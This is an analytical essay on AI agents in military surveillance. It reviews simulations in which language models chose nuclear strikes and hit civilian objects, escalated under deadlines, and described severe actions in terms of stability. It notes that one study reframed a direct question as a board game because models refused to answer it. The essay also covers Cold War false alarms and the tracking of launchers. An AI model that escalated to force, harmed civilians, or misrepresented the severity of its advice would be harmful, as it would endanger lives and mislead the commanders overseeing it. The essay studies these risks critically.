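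Giving reviewers separate evidence would address the failure in Baker and colleagues' simulated votes. A second officer adds little if they see only the agent's label, but has grounds to disagree if they examine the radar image first. The order may matter, because the West Point cadets answered before receiving any advice, while Baker and colleagues' participants saw the AI's marker immediately and did much worse when it was wrong. The two experiments also differed in lighting, time pressure and participants, so they can't show how much the order contributed. A force could measure the effect of order by showing half its reviewers the label first and the other half the evidence first.

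Richard and colleagues recommend counting refusals and recording the reasons for them. The reasons can reveal a pattern, such as an agent repeatedly mistaking fuel tankers for launchers. The count alone is hard to interpret. If reviewers refuse 2 percent of recommendations, they may be catching every mistake by an agent that is wrong 2 percent of the time, or missing four out of five mistakes by an agent that is wrong 10 percent of the time.

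Asking for reasons only when an officer refuses would also make approval the easier choice, especially for someone who is tired. A command could avoid this by requiring a short note for every decision. For an approval, the officer would name the piece of evidence they had checked, for example "radar image, 02:15".

A command could plant test cases to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch. Suppose it inserts 50 recommendations it knows are wrong, and reviewers refuse 40 of them. Their catch rate is about 80 percent, with a plausible range of 67 to 89 percent. If the agent makes 20 real mistakes in 1,000 recommendations and reviewers catch them at the same rate, they will stop 16 and let four through. The command must also count the correct recommendations that reviewers refuse, because an officer who refused everything would catch all 50 planted errors.

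The planted cases might also keep reviewers more alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. There seems to be no published trial of planted cases in military targeting, so the size of any benefit is unknown. A planted target that reached a weapon during live operations could kill someone, so exercises are a safer place to start.

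The planted errors also need to resemble the real ones. Mislabelling a truck as a launcher tests whether reviewers look at the picture, but not whether they could catch an outdated database entry like the one in Minab. To test that, the command would have to plant such an entry and leave the correct information in a separate source that reviewers must consult.

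## How language models behave in simulated crises

A reviewer can check the label "launcher" against a radar image, but will find it harder to judge whether a summary by a team of AI agents exaggerates the threat from an opponent, or whether the options the team ranks first are biased towards force. Researchers have looked for this bias by having language models play out invented crises and counting how often the models choose threats, strikes and nuclear weapons.

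Much of the later work builds on a 2024 study by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, one model ran all eight invented nations. Every day, each nation chose from a list of actions ranging from diplomatic visits to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The team tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. To calculate an escalation score, they added points that rose steeply with the severity of each action and subtracted points for peaceful steps.

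Most of the models escalated. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern, which makes it hard to design safeguards. In the same year, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario.

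### Twenty-one games between nuclear powers

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) lead rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One fictional state had the better nuclear arsenal and the other had the larger army.

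On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next action. They then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Neither model could see the other's choice until both had moved. They picked from 30 actions described in words. Payne ranked the actions with numbers that the models never saw. The table lists some of the actions.

| Value | Action | Meaning |
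|---|---|---|
| 0 | Return to Start Line | All forces go back to their positions before the crisis |
| 80 | Major Conventional Operations | Full-scale assault without nuclear weapons |
| 125 | Nuclear Signaling | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 175 | Nuclear Posturing | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward |
| 350 | Nuclear Threat | Target the opponent's forces and demand withdrawal |
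| 450 | Limited Nuclear Use | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | Expanded Nuclear Campaign | Several tactical strikes and a threat of worse |
| 850 | Strategic Nuclear Threat | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| 950 | Final Nuclear Warning | Prepare a strategic strike as a last chance |
| 1000 | Strategic Nuclear War | Attack the capital and population centres |

Eight more actions, from a symbolic concession to complete surrender, have values below zero. No model chose any of them in any game. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the rules explain at least part of it. The side whose action has the higher value gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins the game. Casualties do not count toward victory. A side that makes a concession therefore loses territory unless its opponent concedes at least as much.

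Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back down. After an action at 125 or above, the opponent de-escalated on the next turn 25 percent of the time. For actions at 450 or above, the figure is 18 percent in the main text and 14 percent in an appendix.

### What the 95 percent refers to

Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 20 of the study's 21 games (95 percent). At least one side reached 450 or above, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use, also in 20 games. In the game without nuclear use, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went above 125. Some accounts of the study give its best-known figure, 95 percent, for signalling and others for use, but the paper reports it for both.

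Payne's count uses the word "use" loosely, since it includes the actions at 850 and 950, which are threats. A model that jumped from 350 to 850 would be counted without having fired anything. Payne reports three cases in which a state made such a threat without the full effects of nuclear war. Even if these came from three separate games without a strike, 17 of the 21 games, or 81 percent, would still have included a strike.

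The 95 percent is also a share of games, not decisions. An appendix lists 28 choices at 450 or above made before a game's final turn. The final turns of all 21 games add at most 42 more, two per game. So at most 70 of roughly 650 decisions, or about 11 percent, were at that level. A single choice at that level is enough to count the whole game, and two models have 32 chances to make one in a 16-turn game.

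### Chosen escalation and imposed accidents

The simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more severe one to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act. Any action at 125 or above carried a 5, 10 or 15 percent chance of such an accident, depending on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. An accident moved the action up by one to three steps. The side whose action had changed learned that it was an accident, but its opponent saw only the action.

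If each nuclear-level action has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident, a game with 20 such actions has an 88 percent chance of at least one accident. Payne recorded accidents in 86 percent of the games.

A side reached Strategic Nuclear War, the top step at 1000, three times. Two of these were accidents in which GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 and 725, and the simulation raised both to 1000. Some of the paper's footnotes describe the result as GPT-5.2's choice, but the main text makes clear that it was not. Gemini was the only one of the 42 sides in the 21 games to choose the top step deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game about an expected first strike. Claude never reached it.

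Payne separates choices from accidents only at the top of the scale. At lower levels, a three-step accident could take a model that chose only to move tactical weapons forward (175) up to 450. The number of games in which a model deliberately used a nuclear weapon may therefore be lower than the headline figure.

### The effect of deadlines

Nine games had no deadline in the scenario and could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had limits of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the end won. GPT-5.2 reached 450 or above in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. Its average action rose from 78 without a deadline to 200 with one, while the averages for Claude and Gemini hardly changed. In one deadline game, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", chose a limited nuclear strike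 and won.

Payne suggests that safety training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. If he is right, a test without time pressure could make a model look much safer than it is.

However, the deadline games also used different scenarios. The text of one stated that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Another stated that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. A model that followed these texts would probably use nuclear weapons more often even without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects, but notes that each model behaved consistently across scenarios. The contest over mineral deposits supports him, because its text does not mention nuclear weapons and GPT-5.2 still reached between 450 and 725 in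 both of its games.

A cleaner test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline. An appendix mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, but gives no figures.

### Single questions about real states

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) at CSIS and Scale AI tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on short scenarios with no opponent, score or turns. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and asked the models to recommend one action for a real state. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The team varied the states and added sentences to produce 9,514 prompts, then ran each prompt five times, shuffling the options every time.

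No model recommended using a nuclear weapon in more than 2 percent of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rates of recommending both nuclear use (1.9 percent) and no escalation (58 percent), so a single average would misrepresent its behavior.

The models often answered the same prompt differently. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others; for DeepSeek, this figure was 42 percent. A staff officer who asked such a model only once could not tell that asking again might produce a very different recommendation.

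The share of answers with a nuclear threat or nuclear use also varied by state. Averaged over the models, it was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because some states threaten early nuclear use as a matter of policy. Adding sentences to the prompt had a smaller effect. When the prompt said that the state's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, the share rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It did not change significantly for the other five models.

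### A strike that always wins

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a test in which a nuclear strike guarantees victory. Two invented nations, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource in a board game. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and Beta cannot retaliate. The first nine rounds are fixed, and the model advises Alpha on the tenth and last. The prompt says that Alpha's leaders expect to win, and it doesn't mention civilians or ethics. Touchent tested nine models in four languages, with 30 runs for each combination of model, language and situation.

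The language of the prompt changed some models' advice a great deal. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched.

| Situation before the last round | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha is losing, 10 percent to 55 | 97% | 90% |
| The sides are level at 30 percent | 93% | 17% |
| Alpha is winning, 55 percent to 10 | 40% | 0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro also launched less often in Japanese than in English when Alpha was already winning, 13 percent of the time compared with 53 percent. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 percent of runs in every language and situation, so language made little difference to its launch rate.

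In a scenario where Alpha was already winning, Touchent then told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt, the model launched in 93 percent of runs when it was told to reason in English and in 37 percent when it was told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, it launched in 80 percent, which is not significantly different from 93 percent. These results come from one model and one scenario, but they suggest that for an agent that reads foreign radio intercepts, the language in which it writes its analysis may matter more than the language of the intercepts.

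The instruction to reason in English by itself raised the share of English runs in which Claude Sonnet launched from 40 percent to 93 percent. A designer might add such an instruction to make the logs easier to read, without expecting it to change the advice.

Another Claude model translated the prompts, so differences in wording could explain some of the results, but not the fall from 93 to 37 percent. Both conditions in that comparison used the same English prompt.

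### Models compared with students

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six models with groups of students at American universities who had taken part in four exercises, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group played a government or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. The models received the same background material and options.

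In the first round, the models matched the students' choices between 25 percent (Grok) and 54 percent (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent. Each choice had three to six options, so random picks would match 17 to 33 percent of the time. The models therefore predicted the students' second-round choices little or no better than chance.

Differences in procedure may explain part of the fall. The students heard and discussed the results of the first round before they chose again. The models had to give every actor's moves for both rounds in one answer, so they apparently chose the second-round moves without any results from the first.

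Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. The students escalated moderately, while Gemini, Claude and Mistral escalated more markedly. Yet the models justified their choices mainly in terms of stability and de-escalation. An officer who judged a recommendation by its tone could therefore underestimate the severity of the recommended action.

The comparison does not show that the models chose badly, because the students' answers were not a standard for correct choices. Students are also a weak substitute for experienced commanders.

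### Strikes on civilian objects

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, measured which targets models choose. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted for nations in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. All three models targeted civilian objects, breaking the law-of-war rule that attackers must distinguish these from military objectives. Breach rates ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Gemini averaged 0.90.

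Drinkall also gave each strike a value for its expected civilian casualties. The average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Tolerance for civilian harm thus grew during a crisis, much as severity did in the student exercises.

This study is the closest of these to targeting work, but its models chose from a catalogue of actions and so knew what each target was. The school in Minab was on a target list because a database described it wrongly, so even a model that always refused to attack schools would not have recognised it as one. Drinkall presents the study as a proof of concept and does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave.

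### One model in three tests

GPT-5.2 took part in three of the nuclear tests, with very different results.

| Test | What GPT-5.2 had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | Reached 450 or above in 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a state for up to 12–20 turns | Reached 450 or above in 8 of 8 games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five actions to a real state | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
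| Touchent | Make the last move against an unarmed opponent | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

Some of the gap arises because each game contains many decisions. A model that used a nuclear weapon in 2 percent of its decisions would do so at least once in 28 percent of 16-turn games. But the number of decisions can't explain nuclear use in all eight games, or a launch rate of nearly 100 percent for a single decision. The rules and the prompt must account for most of the difference, so none of these figures is GPT-5.2's general rate of nuclear escalation.

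The game framing may explain the launches. Touchent used a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model's launch rate in the game is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if a user openly asked for such advice. But a deployed agent also receives its information as text, and an exercise and a real crisis could look the same to it. A model that escalates when it thinks it is playing a game would be dangerous if it mistook a real war for one.

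Payne responds to the criticism that his Cold War setting primed the models. He argues that some historical grounding is useful because it lets a model draw on what it has learned about strategy. He also had each model play both states, and its style stayed recognisable. Finally, he argues that the setting cannot have dictated the outcome because the three models behaved very differently under the same prompts. But the prompts may still have raised the models' general level of aggression, since a prompt could push all three towards nuclear use and leave the differences between them intact.

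The lack of human players for comparison is a more serious problem. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but no leader since 1945 has made decisions under the game's rules, in which the more severe action wins territory. He concedes that the historical record includes only crises that ended without nuclear use. People, too, might use nuclear weapons often in a game where nobody dies. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same scenarios, scoring and deadlines. Jensen and colleagues also have no human answers and recommend collecting them from experts.

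Newer models have replaced many of those in these studies, as Payne expected, so the exact rates are of little use to a force choosing a model today. In several generations of models, behaviour has varied with prompts and deadlines and between repeated runs, so a force should test any new model for this variation.

### From head of state to intelligence analyst

The Pentagon's surveillance agents would influence a crisis through their reports, less directly than a president would, and nobody has proposed giving them a president's powers. Suppose a team of agents detects launchers leaving a garrison during a crisis. It could report "launchers dispersing, consistent with attack preparation" or "launchers moving, as in last year's exercise". It could put the records of past exercises first or leave them out. Both reports could be literally accurate, but the commander might respond to them very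 differently.

A model's behaviour when playing a head of state in a simulation is a poor guide to how it would write a surveillance report. A model that refuses to recommend a strike might still describe every movement as hostile, because a warning seems like the cautious answer. A model might also summarise a radar image accurately even though it readily launches attacks in a board game.

Payne's most relevant data for threat detection are the models' predictions. On every turn, the models forecast the opponent's next action, which is close to an analyst's job. GPT-5.2 underestimated opponents' aggression by an average of 43 points on the scale, and by at least 200 points in 11 percent of its forecasts. Gemini overestimated it by an average of 55 points, and Claude came within 6. In a warning system, underestimates like GPT-5.2's would lead to missed attacks, and overestimates like Gemini's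 to false alarms. However, the models faced different opponents, which may explain some of the contrast.

Jensen and colleagues defend their narrow multiple-choice test because it let them change one thing at a time and compare repeated answers without interpreting them. They did not intend it to reproduce how anyone should use a model. But the options left out asking for more information, which may be the most important request a surveillance agent can make. When the team added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers.

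### An experiment with surveillance agents

Researchers could first test the agents' summaries directly, without involving officers. They would create files of radar reports, images and intercepts for, say, 100 invented crises, with the opponent preparing an attack in half of them and holding an exercise in the other half. A team of agents would summarise each file several times, and human analysts would summarise the same files. The researchers could then count how often the agents' and analysts' summaries described an exercise as an attack or missed preparations for an attack, and measure how much the agents' summaries changed between runs.

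The second stage would test whether the summaries change decisions. Researchers would randomly give officers either the agents' summary or the analysts', and the officers would choose whether to wait, ask for more information, raise the alert or strike. Suppose officers who read the analysts' version raised the alert or struck in 20 percent of the harmless crises, and those who read the agents' version did so in 30 percent. The researchers would need about 290 independent decisions in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. They would also have to count the real attacks that officers ignored.

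None of the studies described here ran this experiment. The tests with West Point cadets measured how people respond to an AI's label for a single aircraft, not to a summary of a developing crisis. As of August 2026, Jensen and colleagues still listed studies of how people and models interact, and tests of complete intelligence analysis systems, as future work. They expect a system with its own instructions, documents and tools to behave differently from the bare models they tested. A university could run the first stage with publicly available models, but only a military force or its contractors could run it on the agents that commanders will use.

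## How faster detection could cause escalation

A team of agents could contribute to escalation without recommending force. It might falsely report an attack, and a commander might believe the report. Two opponents with fast surveillance might each react to the other's precautions before either checked the original alarm. Agents that tracked an opponent's missile launchers too well could also make that opponent fear losing its nuclear forces. The Cold War provides good evidence about false alarms, but much less about the other two dangers.

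### A simulated attack on a live display

By 1979 the United States was watching for Soviet missiles with infrared satellites, which detected the heat of a missile's motor, and ground radars, which later tracked the missile itself. NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers, and to two national command centres, one of them in the Pentagon.

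The satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, so they also picked up other sources of heat. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports that duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, about seven a day. They held another 147 to examine possible threats to North America. Only four events led to the next level, a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officials.

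One of the four came on November 9, 1979, when a simulated attack meant for testing appeared on NORAD's live display. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) reports that it had the features of an all-out nuclear attack. Sensor data exposed the error. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) passed on a memo in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines while working radars detected none. Satellites showed no launches either. Officers noticed inconsistencies within about a minute and judged the warning false in less than six.

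By then, ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, the latter without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Kimball (2019) writes that US bombers and missiles also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered higher alert measures for any nuclear forces. According to a headline in a later National Security Archive collection, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which conflicts with Brown's six minutes. NORAD could not reproduce the fault in its own tests, and its commander, Hartinger (1980), left open whether a person or a computer had caused it.

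### The twos of June 1980

Seven months later, a faulty chip at NORAD caused three more false alarms. NORAD constantly checked its communication lines by sending the other centres a message in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos.

On June 3, 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. About two minutes after the first reading, SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their planes and start the engines. The screen later showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles, while the Pentagon's showed 220 that had supposedly landed, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

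Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that three observations exposed the error within minutes. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the centres were receiving different numbers. NORAD's own screen never showed the false data, and at the time NORAD had no way to see what it was sending to the other centres.

The alarm continued even after the officers had recognised the error. According to Pavel Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), NORAD reported at 2:28 a.m. that no sensor had detected an attack, but at 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater explain that the officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Instead, the conference triggered the takeoff of an airborne command post in the Pacific as a further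 precaution. Three days later, the false warning returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, and SAC again sent its crews to their aircraft.

Brown also worried that repeated false alarms would lead someone to ignore a real one. Despite the fixes, NORAD's system was still producing false events five years later, according to GAO (1985).

### Petrov's five missiles

On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds above a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor, which registered it as hot exhaust. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, whose job was to check such warnings, reported a false alarm because he decided that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. Radar had also not confirmed the launches, although the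 computer rated the warning as highly reliable, according to Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*.

The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. Forden and colleagues estimate that satellites could give about 30 minutes' warning and radars about 15. Even in a real attack, the radars would have shown nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes after the satellite warning.

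Petrov is often credited with preventing a nuclear war, but Podvig told Korducki that nobody would have launched anything based on that warning. The alert also went to higher command centres, and Soviet leaders would have decided to fire only after nuclear weapons had exploded on their territory.

These cases show that false warnings occur and that forces may take precautions before checking them. None led to a nuclear strike, so it remains an inference that a false warning could cause one. The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argues that the American alarms could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

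### What agents would have needed to see

A team of agents would have needed the satellite and radar data as well as NORAD's messages to expose the American errors. SAC and the other three command centres received data directly from the satellites and from the radars that detected submarine-launched missiles, but data from the radars that detected intercontinental missiles reached SAC only through NORAD. An agent with the direct data could have compared it with NORAD's message in seconds, perhaps before the bomber crews reached their aircraft. After June 1980, SAC told its duty officers to make this comparison under most conditions.

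An agent that read only NORAD's messages would have counted 200 missiles, and so would a second agent on the same circuit. The different numbers at SAC and the Pentagon were a clue that the data was wrong, but a summary such as "both SAC and the Pentagon report incoming missiles" would have left them out.

In 1983 there was less to compare. An agent could have applied Petrov's rule about the size of an attack, but the rule isn't certain, because an attacker might begin with a few missiles aimed at command centres. An agent could also have calculated that the sun, the satellite and the Montana base were in line, but it would have had reason to do so only if somebody had already suspected that reflected sunlight could look like a launch.

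Podvig draws a less hopeful lesson from the June 1980 false alarm. The officers could see sensor data that showed no attack, but they still gave considerable weight to a screen of random numbers. He asks what would have happened if the screen had displayed a sophisticated AI's assessment of the situation. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there understood how the software had produced the assessment.

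### When each side reacts to the other

Precautions can be visible to the opponent. After the alarms of 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see the American alert on their own warning systems and start a "chain reaction". An official said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones, but would not rule out a chain reaction.

A simple model with invented numbers shows when such a reaction would grow. Two states, Blue and Red, each have an alert level, where zero is normal peacetime readiness. Red sets its level at 1.5 times Blue's last level, and Blue sets its own at a fixed fraction of Red's. A false alarm first raises Blue's level to 10.

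| Step | Blue responds at 0.5 times Red's level | Blue responds at 0.8 times Red's level |
|---|---|---|
| Blue after the false alarm | 10 | 10 |
| Red | 15 | 15 |
| Blue | 7.5 | 12 |
| Red | 11.3 | 18 |
| Blue | 5.6 | 14.4 |
| Red | 8.4 | 21.6 |
| Blue | 4.2 | 17.3 |

Each time Red responds and Blue responds again, Blue's level is multiplied by the product of the two factors. In the left-hand run the product is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the alerts fade despite Red overreacting every time. In the right-hand run it is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so the alerts grow, although Blue always responds with less than it sees and might consider itself restrained.

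Even if faster agents change neither factor, they fit more exchanges into the time it takes to check the alarm. Suppose the check takes six minutes, about as long as in 1979. If an exchange takes ten minutes, Blue discovers the error before it first responds to Red. If an exchange takes one minute, Blue's level has reached 30 and Red's 37 by the time the check ends. Red's alert is now real, so Blue still has something to fear after it learns that the original alarm was false.

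A pause gives Blue time to check. If Blue holds its level at 12, Red stays at 18, and the two governments can talk. If they learn nothing during the pause and go back to the same factors, both levels start growing again.

A limit stops the growth but leaves both sides on high alert. If Blue never goes above 15, Red settles at 22.5. To bring the levels down, at least one side must respond less strongly. If Blue then cuts its factor to 0.5, its next level is 11.3, Red's is 16.9, and both continue to fall.

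But if Red really is preparing an attack, a pause or a limit leaves Blue less ready for it. Hart and Goldwater defended SAC's decision to start its bombers' engines, arguing that the planes have only a few minutes to escape an attack on their airfields.

Real states don't follow a fixed multiplier. They may ignore small changes, respond suddenly to large ones or call each other. Nobody can measure the two factors during a crisis, so the model can help explain how a spiral might work but can't be used to estimate how likely one is.

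The historical evidence covers only some of the steps. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev protested to Carter about the 1979 alarm, but newspapers had already reported it, and it is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had detected the American alert.

The events of late 1983 come closer to the model. Soviet leaders worried that a NATO nuclear exercise, Able Archer 83, might be cover for an attack. The Soviet Union put strategic nuclear forces on alert, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), and Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* describes alert aircraft in East Germany. A declassified US review concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations on a "hair trigger". This is evidence that one side can react to the other's harmless activity,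 but not that each side's alerts raised the other's over several rounds.

### Tracking launchers and submarines

Better tracking could cause escalation even if every report were accurate. Many states put missiles on trucks or submarines so that an opponent cannot find and destroy them all. This protects their second-strike capability, which is the nuclear force they could still fire after an attack.

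Suppose a state has 50 mobile launchers and believes its opponent can track and destroy half of them. It expects to keep 25. If it comes to believe that the opponent's agents can find 95 percent, it expects to keep two or three. Its leaders then have reasons to do several dangerous things:

- They could disperse the launchers from their garrisons early in a crisis. The opponent might interpret this as preparation for an attack and raise its own alert.
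- They could delegate authority to fire, so that an attack on the capital would not prevent retaliation. More people could then launch by mistake or without permission.
- They could strike early, while they still had all 50 launchers.

Cold War evidence suggests that fear of losing nuclear forces can lead states to delegate the authority to launch them. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter largely because it feared an American strike on its leadership and central controls. Under conditions such as nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could send launch orders to the missiles. SAC bomber crews also acted in haste, starting their engines on ambiguous data because an attack could destroy the bombers on the ground. Both cases predate AI agents, and neither involved an opponent that could suddenly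 track mobile launchers, so the claim that agents would create the same pressure is an inference.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states with more confidence in their second strike are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in nuclear matters. If so, agents that reduced a state's confidence could push it towards riskier automation of its own. The state doing the tracking may also change its behaviour. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) hypothesise that certainty about a technology leads to aggressive campaigns against an opponent's forces, and that uncertainty leads to restraint. If both hypotheses are right, tracking would be safer when planners were less certain of it.

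### Why tracking may not be good enough

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. In that time, a mobile launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel up to 20 kilometres from its last known position, which puts it anywhere in an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would limit where it could go, but the attacker would still have to track the launcher until impact and redirect the missile in flight, or use a weapon based much closer.

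The attacker would also have to find nearly all the launchers at once. If agents track each of the 50 with 95 percent reliability, and their failures are independent, the chance of tracking all 50 at once is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. At 99 percent reliability it is about 61 percent, which still leaves a large chance that a nuclear missile survives. Failures may also happen together, for example when jamming blinds several sensors. Tunnels and camouflage also make launchers harder to find.

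Satellites can't easily watch a submerged submarine because light and most radio waves travel only a short way through seawater. Searchers depend mainly on sound, and a quiet submarine may be hard to hear above shipping and waves. A day after it was last detected, a submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere within 120 nautical miles of that position, an area of about 45,000 square nautical miles. Agents might connect faint reports that human analysts missed, but they can't recover a sound that no sensor recorded.

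These difficulties make a successful first strike unlikely, but the state that owns the launchers is still under pressure. It sees announcements about the opponent's agents but not their classified failure rates, so it may assume that the tracking works better than it does. A successful strike would require locating almost every launcher correctly, but the state may change its behaviour as soon as it doubts that enough will survive.

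### How surveillance can calm a crisis

Better surveillance can also reduce the risk of war, and the false alarms support this view. In both American cases, data from working sensors helped expose an error in a computer or communication line. In the Soviet case, the satellites could not check the reflection from a second angle. Forden and colleagues note that the Soviet Union apparently added a second view the following year by assigning a satellite in a different orbit to watch the same missile fields.

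A real launch in March 1980 shows how more information can calm a situation. The Soviet Union launched submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands during training. The possible path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980). The resulting threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once officers determined that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory.

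CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that algorithms should help deterrence if they reduce uncertainty about what an opponent is doing, and that writing on accidental escalation often neglects this effect. Agents could also look for preparations that ought to accompany an attack. When one satellite reports a launch, they could check whether the opponent's bombers are still parked and its submarines still in port. Finding no preparations could reassure a commander, while finding some would give the commander time to prepare or negotiate.

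Surveillance can calm or alarm the state being watched, depending partly on how closely it follows that state's forces. A daily photograph of a garrison shows whether the launchers have left, but not where they went. Continuous tracking after they leave also gives an attacker their location for targeting. The same team of agents could do both, and the state being watched would struggle to tell which they were doing.

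### Wargames with human players

CSIS tested part of this in a 2023 game with 29 players, who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led a fictional state in a crisis with a nuclear rival. One group received an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other was told they were unknown. In the first round, each player chose three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options.

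The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and no player relied on military options alone. CSIS concludes that this contradicts the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but the game was too small to give much confidence in that conclusion. If the groups were about equal in size, the game could reliably have detected only a very large difference, such as 25 percent of one group choosing an option and 75 percent of the other. The comparison also tested how knowledge of a rival's AI affected players' choices, not how players would respond to faster warnings from their own agents.

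In the discussions, players who had the estimate widely wanted more surveillance in the region, but recognised that the rival's automated warning systems might mistake it for preparation to attack. CSIS thinks this unlikely, because wars are rare and a system that learns from past patterns would classify extra surveillance as routine. But designers who fear missing an attack more than raising a false alarm, as designers of missile warning systems must, may set a system to raise an alarm even when war is improbable.

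People can also be more aggressive than the AI advising them. In a December 2023 war game set in the Taiwan Strait, the human team took proactive and sometimes aggressive steps to coerce China, while the AI's recommendations were more reactive and defensive, according to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024). This was one exercise with an early generation of models, and language models have often escalated in other simulations.

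In a RAND wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, according to RAND's summary, reproduced in DefenceTalk's *Future of War*. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. A side that does this may leave itself less time to find out whether an alarm is false.

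## What the rules require and where they stop

In the United States, the most detailed rules on military autonomy apply to weapons. Software that finds and recommends targets mostly falls under looser policies, although the law of armed conflict still binds the people who use it to plan or approve an attack.

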